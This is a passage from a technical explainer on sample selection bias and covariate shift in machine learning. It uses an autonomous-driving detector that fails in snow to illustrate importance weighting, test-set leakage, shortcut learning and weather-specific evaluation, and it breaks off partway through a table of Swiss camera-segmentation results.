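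Logistic regression is safe from selection bias only when a logistic curve fits the true relation closely, as it did by construction in Zadrozny's synthetic example. Zadrozny explains the logistic result by the fact that the method models p(y | x) directly, but this is not enough, because the straight line above also predicts y directly from x and still fails.

### Deriving the importance weight

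When the model class does not contain the true relation, training has to accept errors somewhere, and the mix of inputs determines where. The remedy is to count each training case as often as it would occur in use. Let L(x) be the model's average penalty at input x, which under a covariate shift is the same in training and in use. The average penalty in use is

Σ p_deploy(x) L(x) = Σ p_train(x) × [p_deploy(x) / p_train(x)] × L(x)

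The right-hand side is an average over the training distribution, with each case multiplied by the fraction in square brackets, called the importance weight, w(x). If the model will be used on the whole target population, the selection formula gives w(x) = p(S=1) / p(S=1 | x). Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, proved that w(x) is the best choice of weight in large samples when the model class does not contain the true relation.

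The line-fitting example shows the effect. Suppose 99% of the training inputs lie between 0 and 1 and 1% between 1 and 2, while in use the two ranges are equally common. The weights are 0.5/0.99 ≈ 0.505 and 0.5/0.01 = 50. With very large samples, the results are:

| Training inputs | Fitted line | Error from 0 to 1 | Error from 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from 0 to 1 | x − 0.17 | 0.0056 | 1.34 |
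| 99% from 0 to 1, unweighted | 1.12x − 0.22 | 0.007 | 1.05 |
| 99% from 0 to 1, weighted | 2x − 0.67 | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| All from 1 to 2 | 3x − 2.17 | 1.34 | 0.0056 |

Weighting reduces the average error in use from 0.53 to 0.089, but it makes the line's error about 13 times larger on the range that supplied nearly all the data. If a simple detector has to handle both summer and winter, weighting may likewise make it somewhat less accurate in summer.

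In *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, Huang, Smola and colleagues ran a noisy version of such a test, taken from Shimodaira. They fitted a line to 100 points scattered around the curve y = x³ − x, with training inputs centred on 0.5 and test inputs centred on 0. The unweighted line predicted the test points very poorly, and they compared three ways of weighting the training points. Their own method was more accurate than weighting by the true ratio of test density to training density, which is possible because the ratio is only sure to be best when samples are very large.

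### What a large weight costs

In the running example, each snowy image gets a weight of 0.1/0.001 = 100 and each clear image gets 0.9/0.999 ≈ 0.90. The 100 snowy images then count as 10,000 and the 99,900 clear ones as 90,000, which matches the mix of 10% snowy and 90% clear images in use. If a detector makes mistakes on 5% of clear images and 50% of snowy ones, its unweighted average error is 5.0% and its weighted average error is 9.5%, the true rate in use.

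Weighting corrects the proportions but adds no information about snow. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would give an average of about the same precision:

n_eff = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The weights add up to 100,000. Their squares add up to 100 × 100² + 99,900 × 0.90² ≈ 1,081,000, so n_eff is about 9,250. The weighted dataset of 100,000 images therefore carries about as much information as 9,250 images drawn at random from those encountered in use.

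Even this is optimistic if the mistakes are concentrated in the snowy images. The typical error of the 9.5% estimate is about half a percentage point, nearly all of it from the 100 snowy images. A random sample of about 3,400 images would give the same precision.

A team can also throw away clear images at random until the proportions are right. Keeping all the snowy images and about 0.9% of the clear ones leaves 1,000 images, 100 of them with snow. This is called rejection sampling, and Zadrozny recommends a method that builds on it.

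### No snow, no weight

If the training data contain no snow, the weight for a snowy image is 0.1/0, which is undefined. Clear images get a weight of 0.9/1 = 0.9, and no training images represent the snowy tenth of the deployment distribution.

The data still limit the total error. If the detector is wrong on 5% of clear images, those errors contribute 4.5 percentage points to the error in use. Errors on snowy images contribute between 0 and 10 points, so the total lies between 4.5% and 14.5%. Narrowing that range requires either images of snow or an assumption about how the detector performs in snow.

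Reweighting requires the training support to include every input that can occur in use. The training data can also include inputs that will not occur in use, because these get a weight of zero, as a sandstorm would if the cars will never meet one.

### Estimated weights

The calculations so far assume that the team knows how common snow is in use. Usually the team has to estimate this, for example from unlabelled images that its cars record after launch. If 1,000 such images are a random sample, about 100 will show snow, give or take 10, and the estimated weight will typically be between 90 and 110.

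Cortes and colleagues worked out how much such estimation errors matter. They group similar inputs together and estimate each group's chance of selection as its count in the training data divided by its count in a larger unlabelled collection. For the learning methods they study, the upper limit on the extra error from using estimated weights instead of exact ones grows with the square of the largest weight and shrinks roughly as 1/√n₀, where n₀ is the number of times the rarest training example occurs in the unlabelled collection. Adding a million unlabelled images of dry roads would therefore do little to improve the estimated weight for snow.

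They also tested the method on nine regression datasets from which they had removed cases unevenly. Both exact weights and weights estimated from groups reduced the error on all nine. On one, exact weights reduced the error from 0.90 to 0.61, and estimated weights to 0.64. For each dataset, though, they tried ten patterns of selection and reported the one where exact weights helped most. The results show that weighting can work, but exaggerate how much it would typically help.

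Kernel mean matching, the method of Huang and colleagues, weights the training cases so that their average features match those of unlabelled cases from the target population, without estimating selection probabilities. It beat unweighted training in all 23 experiments by Huang and colleagues, but did worse than unweighted training on four of the nine datasets tested by Cortes and colleagues. The method's settings may explain part of the disagreement, since Cortes and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose them.

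Huang and colleagues also tested the method where its main assumption fails. They kept 10% of the benign cases and 90% of the malignant ones from a set of breast tumour records, so selection depended on the diagnosis. Matching the inputs still reduced the error, likely because the measurements nearly determine the diagnosis, and correcting the mix of inputs therefore also corrects the mix of diagnoses. In driving, a blurred shape in a snowstorm determines its label much less well.

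### Guarantees and their limits

Even exact weights can fail on a finite sample. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, derived a limit for a single model chosen before anyone looks at the data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ weighted error + 2M·ln(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2·d₂·ln(1/δ)/n)

Here n is the number of training cases, M is the largest weight and d₂ is the average squared weight, so n/d₂ is the effective sample size. In the running example, M is 100 and d₂ is about 10.8. At 99% confidence, the true error is at most 3.5 percentage points above the weighted error. With 100,000 images drawn directly from those encountered in use, the margin would be 1.0 percentage point.

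If only one training image in 100,000 showed snow, its weight would be 10,000 and the effective sample size about 100. The margin would be 61 points, making the guarantee almost useless. These margins apply to a single fixed model and widen when training chooses among many models.

A better proof would not remove the dependence on d₂. The three researchers also show that, under mild conditions, the gap between true and weighted error has some fixed chance of reaching √((d₂ − 1)/(4n)) for at least one of the models.

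In one example, weighting fails even though every input has a non-zero chance of appearing in the training data. The training and target distributions each consist of two bell-shaped clusters, but they share only one of them. Points from the other target cluster appear in the training data only as rare outliers. When the training clusters were 0.3 times as wide as the target clusters, the weighted classifier's error stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing, even with 5,000 training points. At 0.75 times the width, the classifier learned quickly. For bell-shaped distributions, d₂ is finite only if the training distribution is more than about 0.71 times as wide as the target. Below that ratio, a few extreme points can have more weight than all the others combined.

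Engineers often cap the largest weights. In the experiment with the wider clusters, capping the top 1% made the results worse, because those weights were correct and the points they applied to mattered. Averaging the weights within groups of similar size helped the classifier learn faster.

Kimura and Hino describe two other compromises. One raises every weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, a snowy image in the running example counts 10 times instead of 100, and the effective sample size rises to about 91,800, but snow makes up only about 1% of the weighted data instead of the correct 10%. The other divides the deployment frequency by a blend of the training and deployment frequencies, which prevents extreme weights. Both reduce random error but keep some of the original bias. The later section on training methods covers whether weighting changes much in a deep network,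 which can often fit every training image whatever its weight.

### A bound that does not need weights

Weights are undefined for conditions outside the training support. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, took an approach that still gives a limit there. They compare a source, such as clear roads, with a target, such as snowy roads. For every rule in the model class, they prove that

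target error ≤ source error + D + λ

D is the largest change, between source and target, in how often two rules from the class disagree. Suppose two detectors give the same output on every clear image but differ on 40% of the snowy ones. Their disagreement rate rises from 0 to 0.4, so D is at least 0.4, and clear images alone cannot show which detector is better in snow. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on source and target that any single rule in the class achieves. If D is exactly 0.4, the source error is 5% and λ is 4%, the error in snow is at most 5% + 40% + 4% = 49%, and it could be much lower.

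Engineers can estimate D without labelled winter images by training a classifier to tell unlabelled source images from unlabelled target images. The more easily the classifier succeeds, the larger D is. But snowy roads look so different from dry ones that a flexible network may separate them almost perfectly. D is then close to 1 and the limit on target error is close to or above 100%, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee. A simpler model class has a smaller D but may have a larger λ.

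Measuring λ requires labelled target data. If λ is large, no rule in the class works well in both conditions, however much source data is available. Ben-David and colleagues also analyse training on a weighted average of source and target errors. Giving more weight to labelled target data reduces the effect of D and λ, but it also increases random error if there are few winter images.

λ is probably small for recognising pedestrians, since people can do it in both seasons. It can be large for a braking rule that takes only speed and distance as inputs, because the right moment to brake differs between dry asphalt and ice.

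### When the right answer changes with the road

Friction can slow a car by at most μg, where μ is the friction coefficient between tyres and road and g is 9.81 m/s². A car braking that hard from speed v stops after a distance of

d = v² / (2μg)

Once the brakes act, a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) needs about 16 metres to stop if the friction coefficient μ is 0.7, a value typical of dry asphalt, and about 57 metres if μ is 0.2, as on packed snow or ice. A model trained on dry roads to predict stopping distance from speed learns to predict about 16 metres at this speed, which is too short for most snowy roads.

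If μ is an input, this is an ordinary covariate shift, but the training data must still include some cases with low μ, or the model class must be narrow enough to extend the formula correctly to those cases.

But friction cannot always be judged from a camera image, because black ice can look like wet asphalt. Suppose that 1% of the training recordings showing a dark, shiny road surface were made on ice, and that in winter half of such roads are icy. For these roads at 15 m/s, a model that minimises squared error learns to predict the average braking distance in the training data, 0.99 × 16.4 + 0.01 × 57.3 ≈ 16.8 metres, while the winter average is 36.9 metres.

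Weighting by input cannot close this gap. These recordings all give the model the same input, including speed, so they all get the same weight w(x) and their average stays at 16.8 metres.

If sensors had logged the friction during each braking test, the team could weight the icy recordings by 0.5/0.01 = 50 and bring the average to 36.9 metres. That is the best single prediction by squared error, but it is 20 metres too short on ice and 20 metres too long on dry asphalt. The model can only do better if the car can estimate friction before it brakes. Without such an estimate, a cautious design would allow 57 metres on any road that looks like this.

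Selection can produce a similar error even if every recording comes from winter. Suppose half of the planned trips would be on ice, and drivers notice the ice and cancel nine out of ten of them. The recordings then contain ten trips on dry asphalt for every icy one, and the average stopping distance in them is 20.1 metres. A driverless car that made every planned trip would need 36.9 metres on average. This is Heckman's problem again, because the drivers reacted to ice that the recordings do not show.

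## Why a model can pass its test and still fail in snow

Before releasing a detector, a team usually holds back some of its labelled images, trains on the rest, and then checks how often the detector is right on the held-back images. In the running example, where one collected image in a thousand shows snow, the detector scores 94.96% on this test, but its accuracy in use is 90.5%. The team can run the test correctly and still get the wrong figure because the held-back images come from the same collection as the training images.

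### A random test set copies the collection

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a random held-out test as a contract about a model's average performance on future data from the training distribution. The contract covers no other mix of conditions. A random test set has about the same share of snow as the collection, so a detector that is right on 95% of clear images and 50% of snowy ones has an expected score of

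0.999 × 95% + 0.001 × 50% = 94.96%

In use, snow makes up a tenth of the images, which lowers the accuracy to 90.5%.

A larger test set only measures the first number more precisely. With 10,000 test images, the margin of error is about ±0.4 percentage points, far less than the 4.5-point gap.

The pooled score also barely changes with accuracy in snow. A detector that is wrong on every snowy image would score 94.9% on the test, and one that is right on all of them would score 95.0%. In use, the first would be right 85.5% of the time and the second 95.5%. A ten-point difference in use is only a tenth of a point in the test, which is smaller than the margin of error.

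Scoring the snowy images separately helps, but there are only about ten among 10,000. If the detector is right on five out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy in snow is about 19% to 81%. At that rate of snowy images, a test set of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none.

Small groups also cause trouble when a team uses their scores to choose between models. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared ways of correcting models that rely on misleading features. The validation scores, averaged over groups, clearly overestimated the final test performance and sometimes led to the wrong choice of settings. The paper describes the risk of picking a model because it got two rare validation images right by luck. A model that is right on half of such images has a one in four chance of getting both right. If a team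 tries 20 such settings with independent results, the chance that at least one gets both right is 99.7%.

Selection bias in the labels also affects the test. If falling snow hides a pedestrian from both radar and lidar, the nuScenes labelling rule leaves that pedestrian unlabelled in the test set as well as the training set. The test then does not penalize a detector for missing the pedestrian, and it counts a false alarm if the detector finds them.

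### Leakage between neighbouring frames

Driving data usually starts as video, and two frames recorded half a second apart show nearly the same street. If a team holds back a random 30% of its frames for testing, there is a 91% chance (1 − 0.3²) that the frame just before or after a typical held-back frame is in the training set. The detector can then score well by memorising one parked van, without learning to recognise vans in general. Engineers call this leakage. The survey *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) defines it as a misleading relationship that gives a model information in training that it usually won't have in use.

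Professionals do this too. In interviews for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), one practitioner described pooling images from different vehicles and splitting them at random, 70% for training and 30% for validation. Four others gave similar causes for the leakage they had encountered. Those who worked on design and verification said they had never come across leakage, but there may have been none or nobody may have looked.

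Data can also leak between training and test sets when a car drives down the same street twice. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) examined online mapping, in which a model draws a map of the nearby road from the car's cameras and lidar. In the nuScenes dataset, more than 80% of the validation and test samples lie within 5 metres of a training sample. Some existing methods lost more than 45 points of mAP (mean average precision) when retrained on splits that kept training and test areas apart. The new splits also changed some conclusions about which designs work best. Collections of photographs overlap less. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found overlap between training and test images in every dataset it analysed, but the rates for ImageNet were below 2%.

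How much a test score is inflated depends on what the training and test data share. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) trained the same type of network to separate the colours of surfaces from the light falling on them, using three different data splits. The quality score was 17.65 decibels with randomly chosen test frames, 17.28 when the test frames came later in the same scenes, and 16.16 with entirely new scenes. Splitting by time within a scene removed only about a quarter of the inflation, because the characters, materials and lighting stayed the same.

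A stricter split mainly makes the estimate of a model's performance more accurate, but it does little to improve the model. In *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (2026), a wheat-head detector scored 80.0 mAP on a random validation set but 61.5 on the separate test set. With a split that kept near-duplicate images together, the validation score fell to 70.0 and the test score rose slightly, to 62.5. The remaining 7.5-point gap shows that the validation images still differed from the test images in other ways.

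Each way of splitting driving data measures something different:

| What the team holds back | What the score estimates |
|---|---|
| Random frames | Accuracy on more frames from the same drives |
| Whole drives | Accuracy on another drive by the same fleet, in similar places and weather |
| Whole districts or cities | Accuracy on new roads, in the weather the fleet recorded |
| A whole winter | Accuracy in the first winter of a model trained without one |

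*Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025) split two datasets by recording location, so that no vehicle's path could appear in both the training and test data. But it chose its settings using validation samples from the training locations. The settings may therefore suit those locations better than new ones, although the final score is still a fair measure of the result.

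Testing on a winter held back from training comes closest to answering the question in this case, but a team can do it only if it has recorded a winter. The score may also underestimate the finished product, which the team would normally train on all its data, including that winter. If all the snowy frames come from a single storm, splitting by drive may put them all in either the training set or the test set. The interval of 19% to 81% for ten snowy images assumes that the images are unrelated, and ten frames from one drive would provide even less evidence about snow in general.

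### Shortcuts

A detector can also score well on new drives and new streets by using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the collected data but not in other conditions. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, a model trained on cows in pastures and camels in deserts could learn to treat any animal on green grass as a cow. A test set drawn at random from the same data has the same pastures and deserts, so the shortcut works there too.

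The term "shortcut learning" became common through *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), by Geirhos and colleagues. D'Amour and colleagues summarise the paper as arguing that many models can do well on data like the training data, but only some of them solve the problem as people intended.

In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro and colleagues showed a classifier using snow as a shortcut. They trained a simple classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, hand-picked so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it called the animal a wolf if there was snow, or a light background at the bottom of the image, whatever the animal looked like.

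Ribeiro and colleagues biased the training set on purpose to find out whether people would notice, though people often retell this as the story of a model that went wrong by accident. They showed their subjects ten predictions, including incorrect ones for a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. More than a third of the subjects trusted the classifier after seeing these. Trust dropped substantially once they saw which parts of the images the predictions depended on. The experiment was small, and it is better evidence about how people judge models than about how often shortcuts arise.

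The ten predictions also show how overall accuracy can hide a shortcut. The classifier was 80% accurate, but it was right all eight times the background was the usual one for the animal and wrong both times it was not.

A detector trained in sunny weather might find cars partly by the dark shadow underneath them. The shadow is faint under a heavy overcast sky, and deep snow can cover the gap beneath the car. Testing the detector on whole drives or cities held back from training would not reveal the problem if all of them were sunny.

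Newer training methods have not eliminated shortcuts. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, used Waterbirds, a standard test in which the background usually matches the kind of bird. Without correction, accuracy in the worst-scoring group was 57.3%. Finding the training images whose background did not match the bird, and using them to rebalance the data, raised this to 80.8%. This remedy needs some images that go against the shortcut, and a collection without snow may have none.

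### Equal scores, different models

If the training images don't favour one way of recognising a car over another, chance can decide which one a model ends up using. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models with about the same held-out score. These models may behave very differently under other conditions. The researchers found underspecification in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. In some experiments the models differed only in the random seed, a number that sets details such as the model's starting values.

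They separate this from a structural failure, in which the model that best fits the training distribution is wrong for the conditions of use, and they name selection bias as one possible cause. The braking model from the previous section is an example, because it was trained on recordings with almost no ice. Retraining it with another seed would give nearly the same wrong answer.

Recognising pedestrians in snow is more often a case of underspecification. The image usually contains enough information to identify the person, and some models that fit the summer data would also work in snow. But if the collected data includes no snow, neither the training images nor a test set drawn at random from the same data can show which models those are.

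A team can look for the problem by training several detectors with different seeds and running them on unlabelled snowy images. Suppose two detectors give different outputs on 40% of these images. At least one detector must be wrong on each of those, so their average error in snow is at least 20%. Agreement is weaker evidence that the detectors are right, because two detectors that learned the same shortcut make the same mistakes.

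D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests and describe three kinds. In a stratified test, the team divides an ordinary test set into groups, such as clear and snowy images, and scores each one. A shifted test uses data from a different distribution, such as a winter in another city. In a contrastive test, the team changes one thing about an input and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't. ACDC, a Swiss dataset, pairs bad-weather images with clear photographs of the same places. It allows only an approximate contrastive test, because the traffic also differs between the two visits.

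### Scores in old and new conditions often rise together

All this might suggest that ordinary test scores are useless for predicting performance in snow. A large body of evidence points the other way. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They followed the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. For ImageNet, a straight line fitted the results well:

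new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

A model that improved by one point on the old test typically improved by 1.11 points on the new one. This was evidence against the common suspicion that researchers had tuned their models to the old test images, because with such tuning, later models would have gained less on the new images.

Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images. They could recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by including only the easiest images from their pool of candidates. Small differences in which photographs people accepted could therefore move the scores by more than ten points, even when the collection process was carefully copied.

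Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended the finding to other changes in conditions, using more than 3,000 trained models. They plotted accuracy in new conditions against accuracy in old ones and found that the models often lay close to a line. Changing the type of model, the length of training or the amount of data from the same source usually moved a model along the line but not off it. The fit was also good for artificial snow, frost and fog added to CIFAR-10, with an R² above 0.94 (1 is a perfect fit). Computer-generated snow on tiny photographs differs greatly from snow on a real road, but the result shows that models can keep roughly the same accuracy ranking when snow is added.

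The lines are straightest on a scale based on the normal distribution, and Miller and colleagues explain why with a simplified case. Let two classes form bell-shaped clouds of points, with a straight boundary halfway between them. If m is the distance from the boundary to the centre of a cloud and σ is the cloud's spread, the classifier's accuracy is Φ(m/σ), where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t. Now suppose new conditions multiply the distance by α and the spread by γ. The accuracy becomes Φ((α/γ) × m/σ), and so

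Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

With α/γ = 0.7, a model with 95% accuracy in the old conditions would have 87.5% in the new ones, and a model with 99% would have 94.8%. The better model's lead would grow from 4 points to about 7.

This is encouraging for a team choosing between two detectors. But the team cannot work out how accurate either one will be in snow without labelled snowy images, because it needs those images to find the line relating test accuracy to accuracy in snow.

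### When the link breaks

The simplified case also allows the new conditions to move the clouds of data points in another direction, as long as that direction is unrelated to how the classifier was trained. Shortcuts violate this requirement because training favours features that work in the old conditions, and a change of season may alter exactly those features.

Miller and colleagues already reported exceptions. With one kind of random noise added to the CIFAR-10 images, R² fell to 0.44. On tissue slides from a new hospital, accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% among models that had scored 95% on slides from the hospitals used in training. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) collected cases in which models that did better in the old conditions did worse in the new ones. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025)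 showed that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause such a reversal.

Benchmarks may also make the link between accuracy on old data and accuracy on new data look more reliable than it is. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived the conditions under which a change of data exposes a model's reliance on shortcuts, and showed that the link disappears under these conditions. Most of the leading benchmarks they checked still had the link. They conclude that these benchmarks are probably poor tests for harmful shortcuts, since shortcuts that help on the old data may also help on the new data.

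Even where the line holds for a whole test set, it can fail for part of it. An invented example shows how. Two detectors face new conditions in which 84% of the images show rain or an overcast sky and 16% show snow:

| Detector | Old conditions | Rain or overcast | Snow | New conditions, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 60% | 76.8% |
| B | 95% | 88% | 45% | 81.1% |

Detector B scores higher in the old conditions and in the pooled new ones, yet it is 15 points worse in snow.

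Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such hidden groups in real benchmarks. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and used a program to pick out images on which models with higher accuracy on the original data tended to do worse. They then checked the selection with models the program had not used. For a set of wildlife photographs taken at a new location, the correlation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the new photographs was 0.89 over all images. In a group of up to 1,000 images, about 16% of the total, the correlation was −0.77.

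These were not simply the hardest images, because the correlation was close to zero among the images that models most often got wrong. When the researchers had other AI models describe what distinguished the selected wildlife photographs, the descriptions included frost and extreme weather. That fits the winter problem, but it is only a hint, because the researchers found this method of description inconsistent.

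The largest group with a clearly negative correlation made up 6% of a dataset of drawings and photographs of objects, and about 75% of a chest X-ray dataset. The news article *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model could be the worst one for 6–75% of new data. The correlations support only the weaker claim that models with better average performance tended to do worse on those images. Because a program searched for the groups, a team cannot use their size to estimate how often its own cars will meet such conditions.

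It is also unclear how far the finding applies to large models trained on both images and text. Salaudeen and colleagues tested some of these models without further training and found positive correlations even in the selected groups. They warn against taking this as proof of robustness, because the models may already have been trained on the benchmark images, or may not have been trained specifically on either the old or the new set.

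The break also undermines a way to estimate accuracy without labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that when neural networks' accuracy under new conditions is linearly related to their accuracy on the original test, the rate at which pairs of networks agree follows nearly the same line. A team could then estimate accuracy in snow from unlabelled images. But *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that when the data contain a misleading feature, both relationships bend and agreement lies above accuracy, so the team would overestimate accuracy in the case it is worried about.

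The older results still hold for what they measured. A model that scores better in familiar conditions usually also has a better pooled score in new ones, but it still needs to be scored separately in snow.

### What a test report has to contain

Readers can see the gap only if a test report gives the score and number of cases for each condition and lists the conditions with no cases. For driving data, the report should also give the number of separate drives, since many frames can come from one snowfall. Research papers rarely include such detail. According to an analysis cited by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully report their evaluation results.

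Suppose that all ten snowy test images in the running example come from daytime drives, but four in every hundred images the model processes in use will show snow at night. These numbers are also invented.

| Condition | Test images | Drives | Accuracy (95% interval) | Share of images in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 9,990 | 420 | 95% (94.6–95.4%) | 90% |
| Snow by day | 10 | 3 | 50% (19–81%) | 6% |
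| Snow at night | 0 | 0 | Unknown | 4% |

The team can use the last column to calculate a range for the model's accuracy in use. Clear images contribute about 85.5 percentage points, snow by day between 1.1 and 4.9, and snow at night between 0 and 4. The total is between about 87% and 94%, so even the upper end is below the pooled score of 94.96%. The true range is wider, because images from the same drive resemble one another.

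To measure accuracy in daytime snow to within 5 points, the team would need about 385 unrelated snowy images. A random sample from its collection would need about 385,000 images to include that many. It is less work to collect snowy test images on purpose, score them separately and weight the result by how often snow occurs in use. The row for snow at night will stay empty until someone records images in those conditions.

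## How much accuracy is lost in snow, and why

A separate score for snow shows how much accuracy is lost, but not why. In the running example, the detector is right on 95% of clear images and only 50% of snowy ones. More data could recover the lost accuracy if the detector had too few snowy images to learn from, but not if snow hides objects or adds noise to the signal. Researchers call uncertainty that comes from a lack of data or knowledge epistemic, and uncertainty that comes from the signal itself aleatoric.

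A team can estimate how much each contributes by training the same detector twice, once on clear data and once on snow, and testing both versions in both conditions. Write A(train, test) for the score. The loss in snow then splits into two parts:

A(clear, clear) − A(clear, snow) = [A(snow, snow) − A(clear, snow)] + [A(clear, clear) − A(snow, snow)]

The first bracket is the recovered part, which is how much training on snow improves accuracy in snow. The second is the remaining part, which is the gap left even when the training data match the test. If a version of the example detector trained on plenty of snow were right on 80% of snowy images, it would recover 30 of the 45 lost points, and 15 would remain.

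The remaining part is only a rough measure of lost signal, because it also includes any accuracy lost from having too little snow data, and it changes if the snowy test streets are busier than the clear ones. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on how closely the two sets of recordings match.

### Snowy and clear drives on the same roads

Tang and colleagues built the CADC+ dataset to isolate the effect of snow. It pairs the winter recordings of CADC with clear-weather recordings by the same car. The team made the clear recordings in winter too, some only a day apart from snowy ones, so the comparison leaves out most differences between summer and winter, such as leaves on the trees.

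The car had not deliberately repeated its routes, so the researchers had to search more than 400 clear-weather recordings for the best matches. They converted each route into points a fixed distance apart, because the car had driven at different speeds. For each snowy route, they calculated what share of its points lay within a given distance of each clear route. Their first choice was a clear recording that covered the whole snowy route in the same lane, and their second was one that covered at least 95% of it on the same road. If several recordings were equally suitable, a person chose between them by coverage and by the number and variety of other road users.

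The researchers trained a detector called VoxelNeXt to find cars in lidar data. People had labelled only every tenth frame of the clear training recordings, so the researchers used equally few labels from the snowy ones. They also trained semi-supervised versions, in which the basic detector labels the frames in between and a new detector learns from both the human labels and the most reliable machine labels. The scores are average precision for cars, out of 100:

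| Training method | Training data | Tested in snow | Tested in clear weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Clear | 64.2 | 73.5 |
| Basic | Snow | 67.4 | 69.2 |
| Semi-supervised | Clear | 67.9 | 74.5 |
| Semi-supervised | Snow | 70.8 | 73.1 |

The basic detector trained on clear data scored 9.4 points lower in snow than in clear weather. Training it on snow instead recovered 3.2 of those points (about 35%), leaving 6.1. The semi-supervised detector lost 6.6 points, and training it on snow recovered 2.9 of them (44%).

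Tang and colleagues also report a stricter score that gives more weight to cars that are hard to detect. On that score, training on snow recovered only 22% of the loss for the basic detector and 29% for the semi-supervised one. Snow data may help less with the hardest cars, possibly because falling snow hides them.

The detectors trained on snow provide the strongest evidence that snow is harder in itself. The basic one scored 67.4 in snow and 69.2 in clear weather, which was absent from its training data. If unfamiliarity were the only problem, it should have done better in snow.

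Tang and colleagues conclude that snow both adds noise and creates distinct conditions that a detector has to learn. The results support both claims but don't establish how much each effect contributes, which depends on how much data the detector gets. When the researchers used human labels on all the snowy frames instead of a tenth of them, the basic detector's score in snow rose from 67.4 to 70.2. At least some of the remaining 6.1-point gap therefore came from a shortage of labels. More labels would probably raise the clear-weather score too, so the gap would not necessarily shrink by the same amount.

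Semi-supervised training on additional clear-weather recordings also raised the score in snow, by 3.7 points, slightly more than the basic detector gained from training on snowy recordings instead of clear ones. Accuracy in snow therefore depends partly on how well a detector has learned to recognize cars in general, from many angles and distances.

### Mixing snowy and clear data

A company can train a detector on a mixture of clear and snowy recordings. Tang and colleagues trained further detectors on mixtures with 25%, 50% and 75% snowy data, keeping the total number of labels about the same. The basic detector did best in snow with about 75% snowy data, and slightly worse with snowy data alone. They suggest that this is partly because snow does not affect some cars in the snowy test recordings. In clear weather, the basic detector did best when trained only on clear data.

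With semi-supervised training, an even mixture of clear and snowy recordings came close to the best score in both clear weather and snow. Tang and colleagues recommend this mixture for a detector that has to work in both. In this experiment, replacing half of the clear recordings with snowy ones barely lowered the score in clear weather.

They also tested whether software can undo the effects of snow, using two filters to remove points that looked like snowflakes from the snowy training data. If the filtered recordings resembled real clear weather, a basic detector trained on them should have scored close to 73.5 on clear roads. It scored 66.8 with one filter and 68.8 with the other, both below the 69.2 of the detector trained on unfiltered snow. The filters delete some real points and miss some snowflakes, and they cannot easily restore the parts of a car that the laser never reached.

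### Limits of the matching

Tang and colleagues could not closely match 21 of the 74 snowy recordings. For 15 of these, they chose a clear-weather recording from a similar place, such as another parking lot. For the other six, they looked for similar road users, and paired a busy crossing on the university campus with a busy crossing in the city.

The clear and snowy sets therefore still differ in some ways. In the same share of frames from each set, the clear recordings contain about 89,800 labelled cars and the snowy ones about 82,200. The clear set has fewer parked cars, and its moving cars are faster. These differences could raise or lower the score.

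The number of lidar points on each labelled car is nearly the same in both sets, which suggests that the labelled cars in snow were not much harder for the laser to reach. But the count can overstate how well the laser reaches cars in snow, because a car that snow hides completely may never get a label, and snowflakes inside a car's box add points that don't come from the car.

All the snow in CADC fell on three days, so the detectors trained on snow were also tested on snow from those days. In another storm, with larger flakes or deeper drifts, training on these recordings might recover less than 35% of the loss. Tang and colleagues call their results preliminary, and they tested one type of detector on one class of object. A pedestrian returns far fewer laser points than a car, so snow could affect pedestrian detection quite differently.

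### Camera images of Swiss roads

Sakaridis and colleagues ran a similar comparison with cameras in 2021, using models that assign each pixel to a class such as road or person. The score measures how well the predicted and true areas of each class overlap, averaged over 19 classes, and a perfect match scores 100. The models are several years old, so their scores are weak evidence of how today's best systems would perform, but the experiment helps to separate the causes of the lost accuracy.

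They trained one network, DeepLabv3+, on each condition in ACDC separately and compared it with a version trained on Cityscapes, the collection of mostly clear daytime street images. All five versions then labelled the same snowy test images:

| Training data | Score in snow |
|---|---|
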